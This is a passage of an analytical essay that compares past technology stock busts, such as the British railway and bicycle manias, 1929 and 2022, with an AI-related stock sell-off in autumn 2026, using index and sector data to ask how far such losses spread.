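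The financial crisis of 1847 also had a separate cause. According to Crisis Chronicles, a New York Fed history series, harvests failed in England and Ireland, and Britain paid for imported food with gold from the Bank of England's reserves. The law tied the Bank's lending to its gold, so the Bank had to restrict credit, and its interest rate reached 8% that October. Food prices had dropped in the spring on hopes of a good harvest, which ruined traders who had bet on high prices. The panic eased once the government let the Bank exceed its legal limit. According to the research site Railway Mania, policies introduced during the crisis worked better than anything the government had tried before.

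The economy was clearly harmed, but historians can't easily tell how much of the harm came from the railways and how much from the harvest. The effect on other shares is harder to trace. Nobody had a daily share index for the period until Campbell and Turner built one for 1843–50, in *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, to study railway prices.

### British bicycles in the 1890s

Air-filled tires and better frames made bicycles comfortable in the 1890s, and demand soared. Promoters set up 671 bicycle, tube and tire companies between January 1895 and June 1897. Using share prices from newspapers, Quinn (2016) found in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance* that bicycle shares rose more than 260% between January and May 1896. By the end of 1898 they had fallen 76% from their peak. More than half of the bicycle companies in Birmingham, the center of the industry, disappeared between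 1896 and 1900.

The rest of the market was almost unaffected. Quinn also built an index of the 30 largest British companies, and it showed neither the boom nor the bust. The beta of bicycle shares to that index, measured on daily returns, was never distinguishable from zero. This estimate is imprecise because the big companies' shares barely moved from day to day, but the absence of any slump among them is good evidence that the bust was contained.

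The bicycle industry's small size is the simplest explanation. Its listed shares were worth £20.8 million at their peak in April 1897 and £5.4 million in January 1899, a loss of roughly 1% of Britain's yearly output. Bicycle makers raised money mainly by selling shares, most of them priced at £1, so lenders had little to lose. Few other industries depended on bicycle makers. Cheaper bicycles did not change how banks or cotton mills worked, but AI might.

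Interest rates do not explain why this bust was narrower than some others. The Bank of England doubled its rate from 2%, the lowest since at least 1866, to 4% by October 1896. That may have helped end the boom, but it did not bring down other shares.

Most of the people who lost money in the bicycle boom could afford the loss. Quinn and Turner (2025), in *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble?*, compared the shareholder lists of 25 bicycle companies before and after prices peaked. Company directors and people in the bicycle trade had cut their holdings, and wealthy men who did not need to work, especially those living near a stock exchange, held a larger share. Such losses were unlikely to make many people default on loans or cut their spending sharply. AI shares, by contrast, are spread among far more people through index funds.

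### New-technology shares in 1929

The American boom of the 1920s centered on cars, electricity, chemicals and radio. Greenwood and colleagues identify booms in four industries, three of which met their criteria in 1929. Shares outside those industries gave investors little protection when the boom ended.

| Industry and starting month | Industry's return over two years | Whole market's return |
|---|---|---|
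| Chemicals, January 1929 | −47% | −32% |
| Electrical equipment, January 1929 | −41% | −33% |
| Utilities, July 1929 | −45% | −49% |

Railroad shares had lagged during the boom, but they still lost more than 90% of their value by the middle of 1932, about as much as shares in industrial companies.

These figures look more like a general collapse than a technology bust that spread. The economic historian Tom Nicholas reached a similar view in *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (2008). He found that investors valued companies' patents more highly in the 1920s, and that the crash did not lower the value of patents much more than the value of factories and machines. If the crash had mainly been a loss of faith in new technology, patents should have lost more.

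Borrowing made the first falls in share prices worse. By the autumn of 1929 brokers had lent about $8.5 billion to people buying shares, nearly a tenth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. The Federal Reserve had tried to curb these loans, and the New York Fed had raised its lending rate from 3.5% to 6% since early 1928. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933, and the economy shrank by more than a quarter. The bank failures and the Depression can account for most of the losses at companies with little connection to radio or electricity.

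### US technology shares in 2021 and 2022

Technology shares gained 44% in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home and interest rates were near zero. At the end of that year the five largest companies made up 20.2% of the S&P 500, compared with 16.6% in December 1999, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *A Different Kind of Bubble* (2021).

Shares in unprofitable technology companies, which had the most to lose from higher interest rates, peaked in February 2021, nine months before the Nasdaq Composite. The Fed started raising rates in March 2022 to fight inflation, and its main rate was above 4% by December. In May 2022, MSCI found that the number of technology companies trading at less than half their previous high was growing fast but was still lower than in the dot-com crash.

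The largest companies also fell in 2022. Amazon and Nvidia each lost about half their value, and Meta lost almost two thirds. The Nasdaq dropped 36% from its peak and the S&P 500 25%. But the equal-weighted S&P 500 lost only about 11% over the year, and energy companies gained around 60% as Russia's invasion of Ukraine pushed up oil and gas prices. By the 20% threshold, the fall was sector-wide, and the largest companies' weight in the S&P 500 turned it into a bear market for the whole index.

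No recession followed the 2022 fall in technology shares, and the Nasdaq was back at a record by early 2024. The large technology companies had plenty of cash and little debt, and demand for their products held up. Among lenders, Silicon Valley Bank, which served start-ups, was hit hardest. It failed in March 2023 after higher rates had cut the value of its bonds and its customers, short of new funding, had withdrawn their deposits.

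This case involved the companies most similar to those in the AI boom, but it offers little evidence about what happens when investors lose faith in a technology. Higher interest rates hurt technology shares, property companies and government bonds at the same time, so much of the fall outside technology would have happened even if technology shares had not fallen.

### The cases side by side

| Boom | Size in the market | Debt | Links to other companies | Interest rates | How far the fall spread |
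|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | Large | Heavy, mostly money shareholders had promised | Strong: iron, coal, building | Rose to 8% in 1847 | Financial crisis and recession; effect on other shares unclear |
| British bicycles, 1890s | Tiny | Little | Weak | Rose from 2% to 4% in 1896 | Contained |
| US new technology, 1929 | Large | Heavy, among share buyers | Strong | Rose to 6% | Market-wide, then a depression |
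| Dot-com, 2000–02 | About 40% with communications | Heavy at telephone companies, modest at banks | Strong within technology | Rose to 6.5%, then fell | Sector-wide within a year, market-wide later |
| US technology, 2021–22 | About 40% with communications | Low at the largest companies | Moderate | Rose from near zero to above 4% | Sector-wide; S&P 500 in a bear market |
| AI, 2026 | About 50% with communications | Growing fast, much of it off balance sheets | Strong among suppliers | Rising since September | Not yet settled |

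The bicycle boom is the only one in the table whose bust stayed contained. It was also the only one that was small, used little debt and had few links to other industries, so we can't tell from it which of these mattered most. Comparing the larger booms helps a little. Technology made up a similar share of the stock market in 2000 and 2021, but the later fall was milder. In 2022 the largest companies kept most of their customers, while in 2001 telephone companies went bankrupt and stopped ordering equipment. The fall after 1929 was far deeper than either, and it was the only one of the three in which thousands of banks failed.

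Interest rates rose before or during every fall in the table, including the contained one, so a rise is a poor guide to how far a fall will spread. Rates seem to matter more for timing. The size of the boom is a better guide to what happens to the index, and bank losses are a better guide to how badly companies outside the boom suffer.

The AI boom is larger than any other boom in the table for which there are good figures. Its use of debt falls between that of the 2000 and 2021 booms. Its biggest buyers are as financially strong as the giants of 2021, but smaller developers rely on lenders much as the telephone companies did.

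### How much weight the comparison can bear

Historians mostly study famous busts and rarely write books about booms that ended quietly. Quinn and Turner's list leaves out such booms because it includes only those in which prices later fell by at least half. Andrew Odlyzko's *This time is different* describes one in Britain, the railway boom of the 1830s, which came before the better-known boom of the 1840s. After the speculation died down, investors kept funding new lines for about six years, despite tight credit and public skepticism, and earned satisfactory returns.

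*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) describes Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries. He found about 200 booms that required heavy building, such as bicycle factories or nuclear power stations. Three in four ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years, whereas Greenwood and colleagues found a bust rate of about half. Booms that need a lot of building may be riskier because companies can build too much. The gap may also arise because Gildea allowed more time for a fall, or because records of old technologies survive best where the ending was dramatic.

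Builders in past booms got ahead of paying customers, but Warren and Gildea see one important difference in AI's favor. They estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service. That revenue would have to grow 64% a year to cover the data centers companies have committed to for the next two years. The estimate depends on how long chips last, and revenue from AI labs that rely on investors' money could disappear in a bust.

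Share price data from before 1926, when the standard US database begins, are sparse and sometimes misleading. Quinn's bicycle index covered fewer than ten companies at the end of 1895 and 127 by the summer of 1897. Share prices weighted by company size peaked in May 1896, but the industry's total value peaked almost a year later because so many new companies had joined. Some of the quoted prices may not have been real offers. In May 1897 The Economist reported that brokers were telling people who wanted to sell bicycle shares that "in nine cases out of ten there are no buyers about".

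Chance events also shaped the outcomes. If Britain had had a good harvest in 1846, or if the Fed had rescued more banks in 1930, the railway and 1929 busts might have been milder. The wars and inflation of 2022 helped energy companies, which gained while technology shares fell. The table shows that technology busts don't always stay contained, but with only five past booms and at least as many outside shocks, it can't be used to estimate the probability that the next one will spread.

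## What fell in the AI sell-off of autumn 2026

The S&P 500 closed at a record 7,818.93 on 6 October 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher on tech momentum* (2026). By 20 November it had fallen 11.6%, and on 4 December it was still 6.7% below the record. Investors questioned whether the whole AI boom would pay off, rather than doubting one part of the AI business as they had in earlier episodes, so the sell-off is the closest thing yet to a test of how an AI bust would spread.

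For more than five weeks the losses stayed mostly in AI shares. In the week of 16 November almost all kinds of shares fell, and then almost all partly recovered. By early December AI shares were again falling largely on their own. The table gives percentage changes between closing levels. The Russell 2000 is an index of small US companies.

| Period | Nasdaq Composite | S&P 500 | Dow | Russell 2000 |
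|---|---|---|---|---|
| **6 October to 13 November** | −8.9 | −3.3 | +1.6 | – |
| 22 October | −2.6 | −1.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
| **13 to 20 November** | −10.0 | −8.6 | −8.0 | −7.5 |
| 19 November | −2.3 | −2.0 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 20 November | −5.3 | −3.7 | −1.9 | −2.8 |
| **20 November to 4 December** | +6.9 | +5.6 | +5.4 | – |
| 25 November | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 4 December | −2.4 | −1.5 | −0.8 | – |
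| **6 October to 4 December** | −12.4 | −6.7 | −1.5 | – |

The closing levels for 13 November and 4 December come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed* (2026) and *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Most of the others come from the Associated Press.

Only AI-related stocks entered a bear market. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November. By 5 November, CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI computing, had lost at least half their value in a month. The Nasdaq came close to a bear market, down 18.1% at its November low.

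The Dow's small loss partly reflects the starting date. On the day the S&P 500 set its record, the Dow was about 5% below its August peak, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). On 20 November it was about 11% below that peak. Some shares outside AI had therefore weakened before the AI sell-off began, while the AI rally kept the S&P 500 rising. Ulrike Hoffmann-Burchardi, global head of equities at UBS, wrote at the time that "the breadth of the rally has narrowed".

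### Five weeks of mostly contained losses

On 22 October the S&P 500 had its worst day since July, even though most US stocks rose, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026). Between that day and 13 November the Nasdaq lost another 3.4%, while the Russell 2000 gained 0.2%.

In the week of the US midterm elections, 2 to 6 November, slowing AI sales at the data-analysis company Palantir worried investors on Tuesday. The market rallied on Wednesday after Democrats won both houses of Congress, although many technology shares fell. Voters had also backed candidates and ballot measures that sought to limit data centers, and on Thursday 5 November selling became much heavier. The chip index fell as much as 11.2% during the day (Reuters, *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day*, 2026). Software and gig-economy companies also fell (Oreskovic,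 *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, 2026). The Dow lost more than 1,800 points, or over 3% (Compton, *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns*, 2026).

The fall looked market-wide on Thursday but not over the full week. Der Stieg compared the sectors in that week and the week of 16 to 20 November (figures in percent except in the last row).

| | 2–6 November | 16–20 November |
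|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −2.7 | −8.6 |
| S&P 500 without technology | −0.1 | −6.6 |
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | −1.1 | −6.6 |
| Technology sector | −6.7 | −12.2 |
| Communication services | +2.3 | −9.4 |
| Sectors that rose | 5 of 11 | None |

Other reports support the newsletter's figures for the S&P 500. *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (Associated Press, in the Altoona Mirror, 2026) reports a 2.5% gain for the index in the week between these two, which implies the same closing level on 6 November. The closing levels from Xinhua and the Associated Press also give a loss of 8.6% for the second week. The sector and equal-weighted figures come from Der Stieg alone, but losses of 8.0% in the Dow and 7.5% in the Russell 2000 are consistent with its account of a broad fall in the second week.

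The row for the S&P 500 without technology still includes Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla. In the first week Amazon rose 7.9% and Alphabet about 2%. Without those two, the group would have lost about 0.9% instead of 0.1%. Amazon's rise followed an analyst's upgrade that cited strong demand for its cloud services, so optimism about data centers limited the fall in a measure meant to show how companies outside technology were doing.

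The S&P 500 lost 203 points that week. Technology companies took off 197 points, energy companies took off 35, Amazon and Alphabet added 30, and all the other companies together took off about one. Energy was the worst sector, with a loss of 12%, but that was because oil prices fell and had little to do with AI. Consumer and financial companies rose. Apart from energy, the fall was as contained as a fall in the index is likely to be.

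### The week when every sector fell

In the second week, losses were broad through Thursday, then heaviest in technology shares on Friday. From Monday 16 to Thursday 19 November the Dow lost 6.2%, more than the Nasdaq's 5.0%, and small companies lost 4.9%. On Thursday more than 90% of the companies in the S&P 500 fell, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On Friday the Nasdaq lost 5.3% and the chip index 10.7%, while the Dow lost 1.9%.

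Troise and Veiga (2026) reported in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* that most stocks outside technology were rising that Friday. General Mills, for example, rose 3.7%. But the Russell 2000 index of small companies lost 2.8%, so the gains probably did not reach many of them.

The early part of the week is hard to explain as an ordinary result of falling AI shares. In the previous five weeks the Dow had risen while the Nasdaq lost almost 9%. If that pattern had held, a 5% fall in the Nasdaq should hardly have moved the Dow. Either investors were pulling money out of shares in general, or something other than AI was pushing prices down.

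Several events may have contributed to the fall. On Wednesday the Federal Reserve published minutes in which officials expected further rate rises and identified demand from AI as an inflation risk. The war with Iran was continuing. JPMorgan Chase, Mastercard and Visa also reported a cyberattack on outside service providers that week, and JPMorgan and Visa are in the Dow. None of these events alone explains a 6% fall, and the market reports do not establish how much each contributed.

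The week's losses were broad, even allowing for the size of the AI companies. About one in seven companies in the S&P 500 is in technology. If the average technology company lost 12.2%, as the sector did, the average company outside technology must have lost about 5.6% for the equal-weighted index to lose 6.6%. The average technology company probably lost less than 12.2%, because Nvidia's 22.9% fall weighed heavily on the sector, in which case the average company outside technology lost more than 5.6%.

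Prices then rebounded quickly. On Monday 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, and the S&P 500 had its best day since April 2025. The index gained 5.6% over the week, and four out of five stocks rose on Friday (Associated Press, *Stocks jump to close out erratic week*, 2026). Small companies recovered at least as fast as large ones. By Wednesday the Russell 2000 had gained 4.7% for the week and the S&P 500 3.9% (ABC News, *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026*, 2026).

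The quick rebound in shares outside AI suggests that investors had sold many of them to raise cash or out of fear. But on 4 December the Dow was still 3.0% below its 13 November level, the S&P 500 3.5% and the Nasdaq 3.8%. The worst week therefore left similar losses on all three indices, on top of the earlier AI losses, which were concentrated in the Nasdaq.

The equal-weighted S&P 500 probably lost little over the whole period. It had risen in October, so the losses in Der Stieg's two weeks would have left it only about 3.6% below its early-October level. That figure excludes the week between those two weeks, when the ordinary index rose, and the rebound afterwards.

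### The shares that held up

The table shows how companies in the three groups moved on some of the main dates, in percent.

| | Chip companies | Large cloud companies | Software companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 November | Nvidia −8.8, Broadcom −9.9, Micron −22.0 | Amazon +7.9, Alphabet about +2, Microsoft +1.7 | AppLovin +71.2 |
| 5 November, during trading | Nvidia −9, AMD −15 | Alphabet −2, Amazon −2.5, Meta −3.4 | Many fell |
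| 16–20 November | Nvidia −22.9 | Microsoft −7.5 | Palo Alto Networks +6.5, Okta +4.7, CrowdStrike +1.3 |
| 1 December | AMD +8.4, Nvidia +2.7 | Amazon +1.5 | Rubrik −13, Okta −4.6 |

The large cloud companies fell much less than their suppliers on 5 November and rose over that week. This fits the idea that a block on data-center building hurts suppliers most. In the second week the large cloud companies fell along with the rest of the market. Microsoft lost 7.5%, and communication services, the sector that includes Alphabet and Meta, lost 9.4%.

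Cybersecurity companies did best in the worst week of the sell-off. Palo Alto Networks added the most points to the S&P 500, and CrowdStrike and Okta, which manages employees' logins, were also among the ten biggest contributors. Their gains are weaker evidence of rotation than they seem, because the cyberattack reported that week may have increased interest in security companies. On 1 December, Okta and the data-security company Rubrik beat expectations with their results but fell because their forecasts disappointed investors, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

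There is little evidence about how other software companies did. AppLovin, which sells advertising software, rose 71% in the first week after strong results, but that was news about one company. In the second week, Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple together accounted for a little over half of the technology sector's lost points, though Apple lost only 3.9%. The rest of the sector fell by about 13.5%, but that figure combines software companies with chipmakers such as AMD and Micron, which fell more than 13% on the Friday alone. The average therefore doesn't show how well software held up.

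Consumer staples lost the least of any sector in the worst week, falling 1.9%, followed by utilities, which fell 3.1%. The meat producer Tyson gained 10.7%. Staples also moved in the opposite direction to AI shares on several days. They rose 1.4% on 13 November, when technology fell 1.7%, and fell 1.0% on 1 December, when technology rose 1.7%. Investors moving between the two groups would produce this pattern.

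Early December looked more like October than the week of 16 November. On 2 December the Dow rose 0.6%, its seventh gain in a row, while the Nasdaq-100 fell. *Wall Street Schluss* (2026), a German market report, described a flight from AI shares into defensive ones. *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that with an hour of trading left on 4 December, the S&P 500 was down 1.5% even though more of its companies had risen than fallen. The grocer Kroger and the beauty retailer Ulta rose after reporting strong profits, while Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom each closed about 8% lower.

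### What set off the selling

News reports repeatedly give five explanations for the sell-off: disappointing results, the votes on data centers, Nvidia's leadership, Anthropic's stock listing and expected rate rises. They overlapped in time, but some fit the pattern of losses better than others.

Disappointing results hurt some companies, such as Palantir. Nvidia, the largest supplier, reported better results than expected on 17 November and raised its outlook, but its shares soon gave up their initial gains. Investors seemed to worry more about whether Nvidia's customers would earn enough from its chips than about whether Nvidia could sell them.

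The news of 4 December strengthened that doubt. OpenAI was earning about $50 billion a year at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target. SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day in Tokyo. OpenAI's shortfall was the autumn's most direct evidence that AI might not earn enough, yet the US losses that day were narrow. But a weak jobs report had helped other shares by lowering bond yields, so the day is not a clean test of whether AI losses spread.

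The pattern of losses on 5 November closely matches the votes on data centers. CoreWeave and the data-center operators Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN each fell at least 12% at some point that day. GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, fell about 6%. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the US data-center capacity expected in 2028. Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually optimistic about technology shares, estimated that at least 10% of planned AI data centers would never be built. He still expected the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought spending growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029.

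Dina Powell McCormick, Meta's president, said every large cloud company was considering building outside the United States. Two weeks later President Trump threatened penalties for companies that built data centers abroad, according to Der Stieg. Together, the votes and the threat could have made investors doubt that companies would find anywhere to build. No restriction on overseas building was in force by then, so investors would have been worrying about future orders.

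Nvidia's leadership crisis began in November, when Huang lost his job in a scandal, and by 20 November its shares had fallen more than 25%. AMD lost 13.3% and Broadcom 12.1% that day, which points to wider doubts about AI, because Nvidia's rivals should have gained if investors had been worried only about Nvidia. The crisis did seem to affect the mood across AI shares, since they rallied strongly when Huang returned. It also continued to hurt Nvidia, whose shares fell 7.8% on 4 December after hostile questions to Huang in the Senate and a report that the company would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

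Anthropic's listing on 19 November was the largest in history and at one point valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Investors may have sold other technology shares to buy Anthropic's, which could explain some of the selling up to that day, but not the larger fall in technology shares the day after, when Anthropic itself dropped 9.1%. Anthropic rose 11% on 27 November, when the rest of the market also rose. Its share price seems to have followed the sell-off more than caused it.

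Higher interest rates probably made AI companies more vulnerable. Reuters traced worries about financing at companies such as CoreWeave to the rise in US rates late in the summer, and by 5 November the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default had reached a record. But long-term rates fell during the sell-off. The yield on ten-year US government bonds went from at least 5.28% on 6 October to 4.93% on 20 November and 5.02% on 4 December. So if investors demanded a higher return from shares during the sell-off, it must have been because they wanted more reward for taking risk.

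Lower bond yields may have helped contain the losses. On 4 December the ten-year yield fell after the jobs report, and shares in home builders rose on hopes of cheaper mortgages. Traders still saw a chance of about 95% that the Federal Reserve would raise its main rate at its meeting on 8 and 9 December, but they expected two further increases in 2027 instead of three.

The votes and OpenAI's missed target set off falls that were mostly contained, measured over a week for the votes and a day for OpenAI. The broad fall came in a week with at least four pieces of news: Nvidia's results, the Fed's minutes, the Anthropic listing and Trump's threat. They came so close together that we cannot tell from share prices how much each one mattered.

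### Rotation or the start of a wider decline

The two months show that AI-related stocks can enter a bear market while most other shares lose little, though a week of heavy selling can interrupt this pattern. They are weaker evidence of what happens when AI spending falls, because no large buyer of chips announced a big cut, although Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some projects, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters. The effects on the wider economy would take longer to appear. US employers cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, but one weak month could have many causes. Unemployment fell to 4%, partly because people had left the workforce.

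The early stage of a bust is also a poor guide to how far it will spread. In the spring of 2000 the S&P 500 lost about 11% while the Nasdaq lost 37%, and the fall took more than a year to reach the wider market. In 2026 the S&P 500 lost slightly more than 11% while the Nasdaq lost 18%. The S&P 500 fell more relative to the Nasdaq this time partly because technology made up more of the S&P 500. Much of the rest of the difference came from the week of 16 November, when the selling was broad.

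Analysts disagreed about where the sell-off would lead. On 20 November Michael Antonelli, a strategist at Baird, said investors were giving up the idea that unlimited AI spending could support the market, but he did not think this meant the end of the bull market that began in October 2022. On 5 November Simeon Wallis of Aprio Wealth Management had said that worries about data-center expansion were affecting chip shares disproportionately. Hoffmann-Burchardi was still strongly confident in AI when the market peaked, but advised investors to diversify.

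Others thought the selling had further to go. Many analysts and fund managers told Reuters on 5 November that a second day of large losses suggested a change in sentiment. Adam Turnquist of LPL Financial noted that volatility had not reached the extremes at which frightened investors have historically given up and sold. His warning was useful, because although prices rose in between, the S&P 500 was more than 6% lower two weeks later. Ted Parkhill, who runs Incline Investment Management, expected "a lot of turmoil" because not every AI share was correctly priced. None of them forecast a general crash.

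The rebound encouraged optimists such as Luke Lango, a technology analyst, who argued on 1 December that bad headlines had stopped producing new lows. He took this as a sign that sellers were running out of shares they wanted to sell. AI shares fell sharply three days later on the news about OpenAI and Nvidia. But the Nasdaq still closed 6.9% above its November low, so neither Lango nor the pessimists had yet been proved wrong.
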